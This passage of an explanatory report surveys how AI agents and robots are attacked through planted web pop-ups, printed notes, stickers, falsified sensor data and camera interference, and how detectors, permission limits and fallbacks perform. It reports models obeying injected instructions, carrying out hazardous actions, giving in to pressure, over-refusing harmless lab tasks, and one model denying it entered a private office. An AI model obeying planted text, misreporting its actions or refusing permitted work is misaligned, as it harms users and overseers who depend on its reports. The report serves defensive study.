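| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 95 percent of the pages with original injections, but when it protected Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attacker's success rate after 64 attempts fell only from 94 to 84 percent. It also slowed the attacker down, with a success rate after eight attempts of 60 percent, compared with 79 percent without the detector. That delay could be useful if a burst of blocked attempts led an administrator to investigate.

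In this test, though, the detector replaced a blocked page with a notice to the agent, which then carried on. The user might not notice a successful attack either, because the agent still completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 cases where an attack on the protected agent changed something. Blocking also reduced the share of tasks completed on clean pages from 98 to 91 percent.

### Pop-ups that look ordinary

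An injection doesn't have to mention anything harmful. *WAInjectBench*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), compares detectors for web agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that some detectors caught explicit instructions but largely missed attacks that contained none.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, to test this weakness. It has 360 pages based on ten real websites, each with a pop-up that looks like a routine notice, such as a request to sign in again. Only the button's destination is harmful, and a screenshot doesn't show it. An attack succeeds if the agent downloads a file, types into a false sign-in page or grants a permission before the defence raises an alarm. The tests used harmless files, invented credentials and local copies of the pages.

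Some of the agents saw only screenshots, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker had a description of the defence and up to ten tries at rewording or restyling the pop-up. On average, these attacks succeeded 91.87 percent of the time against the screenshot-only agents, across ten defence configurations, and 91.99 percent of the time against the others, across 11 configurations.

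These averages say little about adaptation by themselves, because the original pop-ups already fooled the unprotected agents 92 and 89 percent of the time. Both types of agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and most of the defences hardly reacted to the pop-ups at all. Adaptation made the biggest difference to the few defences that had worked:

| Defence | Agent's view | Success of original pop-ups | Success of adapted pop-ups |
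|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, checks the content | Screenshot | 24% | 78% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and list | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction, checks the action | Screenshot | 61% | 88% |
| DeAction | Screenshot and list | 70% | 74% |
| Examples of safe reasoning in the agent's instructions | Screenshot | 37% | 70% |
| Examples of safe reasoning in the agent's instructions | Screenshot and list | 91% | 95% |

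SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from an image-complexity check that reacted to plain borders and sparse pages. An attacker can change those features without changing the request.

DeAction performed almost as well with the agents that saw the list, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on ordinary pages with those agents. Zhang and colleagues had replaced its original model with the same small model that ran the agents, so a stronger guard model might improve both results.

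Retraining one content detector, WARD, on the attack pages cut the original pop-ups' success rate to zero, but it raised false alarms on harmless pop-ups from 1 percent to 39 percent for one type of agent and 77 percent for the other. WARD had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero success rate was measured on the original pages, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would work if attackers adapted their pop-ups again.

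### Why companies report lower figures

Developers report far lower success rates for injections in their *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic counts resistance to injections among the largest safety gains of Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 percent succeeded after 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.9 to 3.8 percent for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models when the instructions were in content the agent processed. Both companies have since released newer models.

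The main difference lies in how often the attacker may try. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded on only 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks, which is close to the companies' figures. The rates rose to between 31 and 95 percent only when the attacker could revise the text up to 64 times. OpenAI's percentages count individual attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance, an attacker with 64 attempts would succeed 86 percent of the time:

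1 − 0.97⁶⁴ ≈ 0.86

Repeated attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions aren't independent of one another. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79 percent. Attempts evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so a single figure for a model can't describe every product that uses it.

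The tests also cover different systems. AdaptiveVPI used a small open model, whereas companies test their strongest models, sometimes with the product's other protections switched on. Anthropic tests its Chrome extension with and without these protections, against an internal attacker that combines techniques known to work. Companies also choose or build many of the attacks themselves. OpenAI used its own attack model, GPT-Red, to generate its direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules. An outsider may find an attack that GPT-Red didn't generate.

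Even if no attack succeeds in 129 randomly chosen scenarios, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3 percent. The companies' figures better indicate how a current product handles a known attack on an ordinary page. The academic figures are more realistic for a persistent attacker who can watch an agent fail and try again, although they mostly describe weaker agents.

### Printed words in front of a robot

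Robots that use language models to plan their actions can read text in camera images, and anyone with a printer can supply that text. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put paper notes on a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They sent photographs of the table to three models and asked each for a plan to put a piece of fruit in the correct basket. They tested 20 misleading notes and one friendly note in 5,670 trials. The robot arm didn't carry out the plans.

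Neither the friendly note nor notes that looked like ordinary labels caused any errors. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the system or a safety authority succeeded most often, in 57 to 80 percent of trials with GPT-4o and 63 to 80 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. More detailed commands from the user didn't help. When the command stated the whole sorting rule, notes that rewrote the rule began to work, apparently because there was now a rule to replace.

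Each model also had to explain its plan, so Samarakoon and colleagues could separate noticing the note from obeying it. Multiplying the two shares gives the overall success rate:

| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys a note it mentions | Obeys overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 77% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24% | 21% | 5% |

The explanations mentioned the note in 99.9 percent of successful attacks. Software that searches the plan for references to text in the scene could therefore stop nearly all of these attacks before the arm moves and show the operator the note. Samarakoon and colleagues didn't test such an alarm, and it would also flag notes the robot should follow. It would miss most failed attacks, because GPT-4o explicitly rejected only 11 percent of the notes it resisted and didn't mention the rest, so an operator would seldom learn that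 someone was leaving notes for the robot.

Three simple defences worked well here. A warning in the instructions cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7 percent for GPT-4o, 0.3 percent for Gemini and zero for Qwen. A separate call to the same model, to check whether the plan matched the command, cut it to 4.1, 2.9 and zero percent respectively. Software that covered all text in the picture stopped every attack. Nobody revised the notes to get past the defences.

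Covering all text doesn't work for a robot that has to read medicine labels or warning signs. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a "turn right" sign. It may direct a car around a roadblock, or someone may have put it there to send the car off a cliff. They tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text in pictures, and the models either ignored useful signs or followed harmful ones. Six existing defences also made the agents disregard much of the helpful text.

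Their own defence uses separate agents to describe the scene and to decide what to do, and it judges how reliable the text is in context. They report that it preserved more than 95 percent of the helpful cues, while misleading text succeeded only about 3 percent of the time. That is a much better balance than ignoring all text, but the main tests covered only 250 image-editing cases and 100 household-robot cases.

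### Labels and false sensor data

Printed words can mislead a robot even if they don't instruct it to do anything. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, placed stickers in the simulated homes of HomeRobot, a test in which a robot must find an object and carry it to another place. Each sticker named the object the robot was looking for. The robot used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. CLIP also responds to written words, so a sticker that says "cup" can score as high as a cup.

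The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes. In 37 of these the robot picked up the sticker itself, and in the other three it took a knife in front of a sticker. The simulated robot usually failed even without an attack, so Iranmanesh and Liu could use only 59 of 1,199 episodes, those in which it had either completed the task or failed at the final step. They had also added CLIP to the robot, because HomeRobot's own object detector doesn't react to written words.

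The original detector still labelled each object, but the software discarded this label whenever CLIP's score was high enough. If the software compared the two labels instead, a disagreement could prompt the robot to take another look or ask its owner. The software also stored CLIP's label in a map of the home and didn't verify it again, so the robot sometimes came back for a sticker it had seen earlier.

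Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, examined an attack with no planted words. Software on a simulated robot converted lidar readings into a short description of nearby obstacles and passed it to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Dorzhiev replaced the readings with false ones, the model made the robot turn or stop as the attacker intended in all 30 runs of each of three versions of the attack. The model responded sensibly to the description it received, so a detector that looks for suspicious instructions would find none. Comparing the lidar readings with camera images might expose the false obstacles.

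The attack requires access to the robot's internal messages, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with this access could drive the robot directly. But false sensor data would be harder to notice, because the robot's logs would show a reasonable response to an obstacle.

Dorzhiev also built a filter for text that the robot reads or hears. It first checks messages for known phrases and patterns, then sends most of the suspicious ones to a language model for a decision. The filter stopped all the known attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 ordinary commands, but disguised attacks got through in 58 of 570 trials. In all 58, the first stage found nothing suspicious, so the language model never received the message. The filter didn't inspect the lidar descriptions.

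### Limiting what the agent may do

A detector can miss an attack without serious harm if the agent can't do what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues list several designs that restrict the influence of untrusted text. In one, the component that reads untrusted text has no tools, and the component with the tools never sees that text directly. In another, the agent decides on its list of steps from the user's request before it opens any page, so a page can supply a price but can't add a step. A third tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions such as sending private data to an address the agent found on a web page.

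Such limits could stop all three attacks in AdaptiveVPI. An agent looking for the cheapest television doesn't need to download files, enter passwords or grant permissions. If its software blocked these actions, the agent could still click on the pop-up, but the attack would go no further.

A refused action is also a good basis for an alert. The software can report that the agent attempted something outside its permissions, along with the page the agent had just read, without having to judge whether any text is hostile. According to Blockchain.News, ChatGPT has a similar protection called Safe Url. When it detects that the agent is about to send sensitive conversation data to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

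Limiting an agent's permissions helps less when its task requires a risky one. An agent that answers email must be able to send messages, and an attacker can try to misuse that ability through a planted instruction. Limits on actions also can't prevent a false answer, so an agent with permission only to read can still recommend the wrong television. Of the adapted attacks that targeted only GPT-5.5's answer, 81 percent succeeded, compared with 29 percent of those meant to change something.

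## What should a system do when it suspects its inputs, and what do today's models do?

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false. A car that stopped for every alarm would hardly move, but the detector would be useless if the car ignored them all. The sensible response depends on how likely the system is to be right, and on how the harm from a mistake compares with the disruption from being cautious.

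### When to act and when to hand over

C. K. Chow developed the standard rule for this choice in the 1950s and 1960s, for machines that read printed characters and could reject an unclear one instead of guessing. Let p be the probability that the system is right, E the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and H the cost of handing over, either to a person or to a cautious fallback. If acting on a right answer costs nothing, the comparison is:

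average cost of acting = (1 − p) · E

cost of handing over = H

act only if p > 1 − H/E

Suppose a warehouse robot isn't sure which shelf a parcel belongs on. A misplaced parcel costs $5 to find and move, and asking an employee costs $1. The robot should act if p, the probability that it's right, is above 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. Now suppose a car may be approaching a stop sign. Slowing down for another look costs $1 in delay. Driving through a stop sign costs $500 on average, because most such mistakes do no harm but a few cause serious crashes. The car should carry on only if p is above 1 − 1/500, or 0.998.

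### Confidence and suspicion

The simplest way to apply Chow's rule is to use the model's own confidence as p. Designers can check on ordinary inputs whether answers with a confidence of 0.99 are right 99 times in 100. Under attack, confidence is no longer a reliable guide to accuracy, because the attacker searches for an input that makes the model confident in a wrong answer, as the stop-sign stickers did with one classifier. If the attack succeeds, a system following Chow's rule would act on that answer.

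The system needs a separate estimate, s, of the probability that someone has manipulated the input. If c is the probability of being right on an ordinary input and a the probability of being right on a manipulated one, then:

p = (1 − s) · c + s · a

In an invented example, someone has altered 1 in 10,000 road signs. The model is right 99.9 percent of the time on ordinary signs and 5 percent of the time on altered ones. The detector has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent. Bayes' rule gives s with and without an alarm:

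| Detector | s | p | If the threshold is 0.80 | If the threshold is 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.001% | 0.9990 | Act | Act |
| Alarm | 0.45% | 0.9947 | Act | Hand over |

The car should slow down even though more than 99 percent of these alarms are false, because slowing down does far less harm than a crash. If a mistake did no more harm than a misplaced parcel, the system should ignore the same alarm.

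Nobody knows how many signs people have altered, and an attacker can choose a time and place where attacks have never happened. The detection rate comes from tests with known attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the detector may lower it to almost nothing. The absence of an alarm is then no longer reassuring. Designers can measure the false alarm rate more reliably, so they often start from the number of false alarms they can accept. They can accept many more if the first response to an alarm is mild.

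### When stopping is dangerous

For a car, slowing down is usually the mildest response. With firm braking, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing also gives the cameras more frames of the suspicious object before the car reaches it. A full stop is riskier because it can cause a collision if a truck is close behind, and a car that stops in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving.

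Pulling over avoids some of these dangers but requires a correct view of the surroundings, which a system with suspect inputs may not have. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Nobody had attacked the car, but manipulated inputs could make a fallback dangerous in the same way.

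A robot arm can freeze, which is safe if it is holding a parcel above a table but not if it is pressing against someone or pouring a liquid. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a set of safety tests for robots controlled by AI models, includes a task in which the robot is holding a flammable spray can over a hob it has just switched off. The hob stays hot for a while, so the can would heat up if the robot froze there. Cutting the power can be worse than freezing, since a humanoid robot may fall over and a gripper may drop what it holds.

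Carrying on is no safer as a general rule. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes tests of two robot models whose cameras went dark or froze on an old image. The two faults led to different physical failures, depending on which camera was affected and when. The paper recommends that a robot use the information it still has to weigh the risks of both continuing and changing course. The designer also has to decide what happens if the fallback command can't reach the robot. According to *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), an attacker who jams the wireless link to a robot without a fail-safe may leave it repeating its last action indefinitely. A timer on the robot can prevent this by starting the fallback if no valid command arrives within, say, half a second.

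A trading program can hold new orders while it looks for confirmation, which would have helped after the false White House report in 2013. But if the program has just bought shares and stops before making a second trade to protect against a fall in their price, it keeps the full risk. Letting it make only trades that reduce risk doesn't solve the problem, since in 2013 that could have meant selling near the bottom, as a hoaxer might want. Limiting the size of each trade would reduce the damage in either case. If many firms' programs stop at once, fewer buyers and sellers remain and prices can swing further.

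An AI agent that works with web pages or email can ask its user before it acts. Asking does little harm if it happens before the first step that the agent can't undo, but a pause halfway through a task can be harmful. If an agent pauses after cancelling an old flight but before booking the new one, the user may lose the last seat. A security agent that pauses before disconnecting an infected computer gives the infection time to spread. The question should also show the user the page or email that prompted the step, not just the agent's summary, because a planted instruction may have shaped the summary too.

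### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis to protest the companies' expansion plans. Each car stopped, turned on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The activists didn't need to compute a pattern that would fool the cars or know anything about their software.

The cars' caution was reasonable, because an unexplained object on the hood may block a sensor or fall into the road. The activists exploited that caution, and Anderson and Shumailov's "stress jamming" would do the same with manipulated images. A better detector doesn't help much here, because the alarm is correct.

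Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing over, but an attacker can choose the moment when handing over does the most harm. For example, an attacker could make a robotaxi stop outside a fire station, where it may delay an ambulance or a fire engine, rather than in an empty side street, where it would only be a nuisance.

The cone trick is limited because someone has to walk up to each car, in view of its cameras, and anyone can undo it in seconds. But a printed pattern beside a busy road would affect every passing car that reacts to it, and a web page could halt every agent that reads it. The harm depends on the fallback. If 60 cars an hour each slow down for ten seconds, they lose ten minutes of driving time in total. If each instead waits 15 minutes for help, they lose 15 hours, block one another, and may overload the remote staff.

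Operators can therefore limit the damage by keeping the first response short and having the car resume once a new check finds nothing wrong. Unless a crash is imminent, the system can check whether a second sensor confirms the problem before it brings the car to a full stop. Several alarms at one spot are also useful evidence. An operator who receives them together can send someone to look and route other cars around the spot.

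None of this removes the conflict between heeding real warnings and resisting false ones. Someone near a robot's microphone could falsely shout that a child is in the way. A robot that always stops for such warnings is easy to disable, but one that ignores them will sooner or later ignore a real one. An attacker can also halt a robot without setting off any safety response. The trade publication The Robot Report describes FreezeVLA, an attack in which a single manipulated image froze a robot's decision-making. An operator who sees only a motionless arm may mistake this for ordinary caution, so the robot should report why it has stopped.

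### Five models with blurred and falsified cameras

General-purpose AI models can now control robots directly from camera images. Such a model could, in principle, assess the evidence itself and refuse to move the robot when it can't identify what is in front of it. Robocurve, which develops open-source tests for AI-controlled robots, examined this in its RoboSpoof study. The Russian news report *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes the method and results.

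Five models took turns controlling a real two-armed robot: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They received pictures from three cameras, chose a movement, and then received new pictures. All five tasks were hazardous, and the right response was to refuse. The tasks were to stab an object that was in fact a baby doll, put the socket of an extension lead into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and serve someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach.

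The researchers ran 300 trials with clear pictures, 300 with every picture blurred, and 300 with falsified pictures. In the falsified pictures, apples replaced the doll and the socket, a cooking pot replaced the toaster, and the chemical bottles had the labels of ordinary drinks. The real objects stayed where they were. The models attempted the task in 81 of the trials with clear pictures, 263 of those with blurred pictures, and 291 of those with falsified pictures.

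| Share of trials with an attempt | Blurred | Falsified |
|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45% | 85% |
| The other four models | 97–100% each | Nearly all |
| Stabbing the doll | 85% | 100% |
| Serving the drink | 97% | 100% |

The two manipulations test different abilities. A model that sees an apple and a knife has no reason to refuse to stab the apple, so the falsified pictures mainly test whether it can detect a convincing fake, and almost none did. With the blurred pictures, the models could have recognised that they couldn't see properly, but four of the five went ahead in nearly every trial. Gemini 4 Argon went ahead less often, which suggests that more caution is possible. Without a matching set of harmless tasks, though, it is hard to know whether it recognised poor visibility as a reason to stop or was less able or willing to act on blurred pictures.

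The percentages count attempts, not injuries. The bottles and cups were empty, the socket had no current, and a separate AI model judged what the robot had tried to do without checking where the objects ended up. The researchers also altered the pictures digitally between the cameras and the models, which an attacker could do only with access to the robot's systems. Blur is easier to produce from outside, by smearing the lens or shaking the camera's stabiliser with sound waves, but a real smear might not affect all three cameras.

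The rate of 27 percent for clear pictures depends heavily on the choice of tasks. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, tested six models on a similar robot and found far fewer refusals. When the models commanded the position of the grippers, they refused 18 percent of 612 hazardous trials. They hardly ever refused to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster, or a power bank into water. In 174 runs where they tried to put the can on the burner, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models named these dangers when asked in text.

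Sun and colleagues' transcripts also help explain why blur was so effective. Of 69 refusals to stab the doll before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that it was a real infant. One model refused half of its toaster trials in one control mode because it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool". So uncertainty can make a model stop, but in these cases the picture also contained a sign of a particular danger. Blur removes that sign along with the detail. The models seem to refuse because they see a possible hazard rather than because they can't rule one out.

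The timing of the refusals is another weakness. Only 12 of the 214 refusals came mid-task, and in 11 of those the evidence was already visible in the first picture. Models apparently check for danger once at the start and seldom again. An attacker who can switch interference on and off could wait until after that first check.

### Recognising a hazard and continuing

A model may also recognise a problem and carry on. Alt tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction was harmless but the scene was not, such as storing a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge meant for chemicals. The tests ranged from answering questions about an imagined robot in chat to controlling a simulated arm. The share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent in the simulator.

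The increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 percent. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10 percent in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent. The increase conflicts with Sun and colleagues' results, in which every model refused less once it controlled a robot. Alt's models chose from ready-made skills, including one for speaking to the operator, while most of Sun and colleagues' models commanded grippers or joints. The tasks also differed, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

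When the models worked step by step with feedback, they flagged the hazard beforehand in 55 percent of the episodes that ended in a hazardous action. Software that reads the model's notes and holds the next movement when they mention a danger might catch about half of these cases. Such an alarm, which Alt did not test, would miss the 32 percent of cases in which the model never mentioned the hazard. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 91 simulated household scenes. Most of the models recognised the risk when asked, but few refused while carrying out a task, and in about half of the harmful episodes the models never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim.

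A refusal doesn't always last. In Alt's tests, a scripted operator responded to each refusal with up to three rounds of reassurance and pressure but no new information about the hazard. Models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. This matters for any fallback that asks a person for permission, because the operator must be able to overrule a false alarm, but a model can't distinguish an operator who has checked the scene from one who is impatient. A system could instead require a specific check before it resumes, such as a photograph from another camera.

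The safest models also made the opposite error, sometimes failing to complete harmless versions of the tasks. One laboratory task was designed so that the robot would spill a culture during a routine transfer and then have to decide what to do about it, but both GPT models declined the transfer, so the spill never happened.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they answered questions in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 was also dishonest. In 62 of 100 simulations, it denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it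 had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these figures don't indicate how often they would happen in a real home. The figures do show that relying on the model's own report as the alert is risky. Separate software that logged the robot's position would show that the robot had entered the office, whatever the model reported.

Models can sometimes detect faulty inputs and adapt to them. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes tests in which researchers disturbed the cameras and movements of a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra. In one run with mirrored images, the model detected that the scissors were next to its right arm, moved its left arm back and prepared to grasp with the right. In another run, it detected that a movement had missed its target by 129 millimetres. When only the right wrist camera worked, the model moved that arm to search for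 a corkscrew, then used the camera to watch the left hand pick it up. Its instructions had advised using an idle wrist camera when the view was poor.

Looking again in this way is often better than acting or stopping, and a simple instruction may be enough to encourage it. A robot can detect mirroring and missed movements once it moves, because the result doesn't match the command. But a doll that looks like an apple in every picture produces no mismatch before the knife touches it, and may not produce one then.

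### Training a robot to carry on

Some defences aim to keep the robot working under attack, so that it needs no fallback. *Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. It reproduced eight attacks that need no access to the robot's computers, six on cameras and two on microphones.

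Some of the camera attacks add light. A laser can saturate the sensor or, if it flickers, draw coloured stripes across the picture, and a projector can add a false image. Lu and colleagues describe these attacks with a simple sum for each point (x, y) of the picture at time t:

recorded image(x, y, t) = ordinary light(x, y, t) + attacker's light(x, y, t)

Other attacks change the picture after light reaches the camera. Electromagnetic interference can add stripes or combine parts of different frames into one image, and ultrasound can blur the picture by disturbing the image stabiliser. Ultrasound can also stop a microphone from picking up the user's command by drowning it out, and ultrasound or a laser can add a false command that people nearby don't hear.

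Lu and colleagues recorded the effects of real attacks, or took them from earlier research, and reproduced them in a simulator at three strengths. For example, they added the recorded pattern of the laser that blinds the camera with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. This let them test four models on four sets of tasks without repeating every attack by hand. They then attacked a real robot arm using the most effective settings. The attacks caused failures in both the simulator and the real arm, though how badly a model did depended on its design, the task and the type of attack.

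Lu and colleagues used *adversarial training* as a defence. They first trained a model on clean data, then continued training with some attacked data mixed in. They report that this made the model more robust to the disturbances without reducing its performance on clean data. This helps against attackers who want to halt the robot, because the robot can keep working through some blur instead of stopping.

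But adversarial training doesn't produce an alert. The better it works, the less likely the operator is to learn that someone is aiming a laser at the robot, and the attacker can keep trying stronger settings. A separate detector could report the interference while the robot continues. Sahu and colleagues' AD² recognised similar stripes and blur in simulated driving, though nobody has shown that it would work on a robot arm.

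Task completion is also a poor measure of safety. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, changes that helped robots complete more tasks despite camera faults did not consistently reduce physical risk. A robot could put a cup in the right place and still hit something on the way. Tests of a defence should therefore record collisions and excessive force as well as task completion.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

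Because models so often continue with the task, some researchers want a fallback that doesn't depend on the model's decision. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for several layers of protection that take the robot's situation into account. One of these researchers, Fazl Barez, proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter (*AI robots can go rogue*, 2026). In several tests from the BadRobot project, a robot refused a dangerous command in words while its motion controller carried it out, which is a good reason to put such limits close to the motors (The Robot Report).

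These limits have to be simple enough to work when the model is wrong, so they can't cover every hazard. An emergency brake can stop an arm that is about to hit someone, but software that monitors only movement won't stop a robot from pouring bleach into a glass. A zone around a person also requires a sensor to find the person, and an attacker might fool that sensor too. A fixed limit on the arm's speed and force still works if someone blinds every camera, because it doesn't use them.

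## Can the person who receives the alert act on it?

A fixed limit on a robot arm's speed works without anyone's attention. Most other fallbacks only give a person time to decide what to do, so their success depends largely on whether that person notices the alert, understands it and answers in time.

### One real alert in a hundred

Suppose a company's cameras record 10 million inputs, and someone has manipulated 100 of them. A detector that catches 99 percent of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. An employee who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to check them all.

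The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = π·d / ( π·d + (1 − π)·f )

Here π is the share of inputs that someone has manipulated, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. In the example, raising d to 100 percent would add one true alarm, while halving f would remove 5,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

The argument comes from intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system, contrary to what people had thought. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are.

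Operators can combine alarms before anyone sees them. Suppose the 100 manipulated inputs are video frames of five altered signs, 20 frames of each, and that false alarms also come in runs of 20. The table compares sending every alarm, sending one alert per run, and sending an alarm only if a second, equally good detector agrees.

| What reaches the operator | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
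|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One alert per run of 20 | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Alarms from two independent detectors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| The same, but the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

Grouping alerts cuts the work by 95 percent but doesn't make them more reliable. A second detector does, as long as it makes different mistakes from the first, but even a modest overlap in their mistakes removes most of the benefit.

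Waiting for more evidence is another option. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma: acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on how long to wait before responding. A security team may be able to watch a suspicious account for an hour, but a driver approaching a junction can't wait that long.

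### Alarms that people stop answering

People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or turn the alarms off. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded the monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent, but staff heard 187 per bed per day. Of 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that the researchers checked, 89 percent were false.

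That study counted alarms, not missed emergencies. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. The causes included alarms that someone had wrongly switched off. Reporting is voluntary, so these figures can't show how often alarm fatigue causes harm.

Security teams describe a similar problem. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who handle security alarms and interviewed 21. The figure in the title reflects what practitioners said and isn't a measured rate. In many of the alarms they dismissed, the software had correctly detected the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour turned out to be legitimate. A detector for adversarial patches could have the same trouble with a boldly patterned shirt whose wearer isn't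 trying to fool it.

An operator of a patch detector could easily be in a worse position than those nurses. About one in nine of the nurses' heart alarms was real, compared with one in a hundred alerts in the example above. A nurse can also check an alarm by looking at the patient.

### What drivers notice

A driver can still recognize a stop sign that has stickers on it. The driver can't see inside the car's software, and so has no particular reason to think it has misidentified the sign.

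Zhang, Chen and Xiong studied this in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), an online survey of 100 American car owners. The two attacks in the survey were a stop sign with a computed pattern and a "dirty-road patch", which looks like dirt on the road but makes lane-keeping software steer out of its lane.

The participants first looked at pictures, without being told of any attack, and rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7. They could tell the altered pictures from the clean ones, and they trusted the AI less than a human driver. But even for the altered pictures, they rated the AI's abilities above the midpoint of 4 on average, and they were especially optimistic about the dirty road.

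Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives of about 11 seconds. In one, the car failed to recognise the altered stop sign and overshot it. Of the 57 people who watched this drive, 54 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign. That figure somewhat overstates the confusion, because 13 people wrote that the AI had not stopped or that a human had intervened, and the researchers could count one answer in both categories. Only three people mentioned anything malicious about the sign. The size and angle of the sign in the video may have made the pattern hard to see.

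In the other drive, the dirty-road patch sent the car into an oncoming truck. The failure was obvious, and 28 of the 43 viewers blamed it on a fault or confusion in the AI. Several mistook the patch for ice. On average, neither group believed an attack had caused what they saw.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what information a driver would need. Participants answered in their own words and could mention several things.

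| Information wanted | Dirty road (43 people) | Stop sign (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A warning by sound, or by sound and picture | 79% | 33% |
| The reasons for the AI's decisions | 47% | 19% |
| An explanation of its errors or uncertainty | 42% | 14% |
| A request to take over | 26% | Not reported |
| An explicit mention of the stop sign | Not reported | 35% |

These are wishes, and nobody tested whether the information would have helped. Some of it would also be impossible to provide, since a car that has misread a stop sign can't alert the driver to a stop sign. But the car could display its reading of the sign. A driver who sees "45 mph" on the dashboard and a red octagon through the windscreen might notice the conflict, even if no detector has raised an alarm. In the stop-sign group, 25 people seemed not to understand why a driver would need to take over, so a request to take over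 without an explanation might have puzzled them.

### When the person is fooled too

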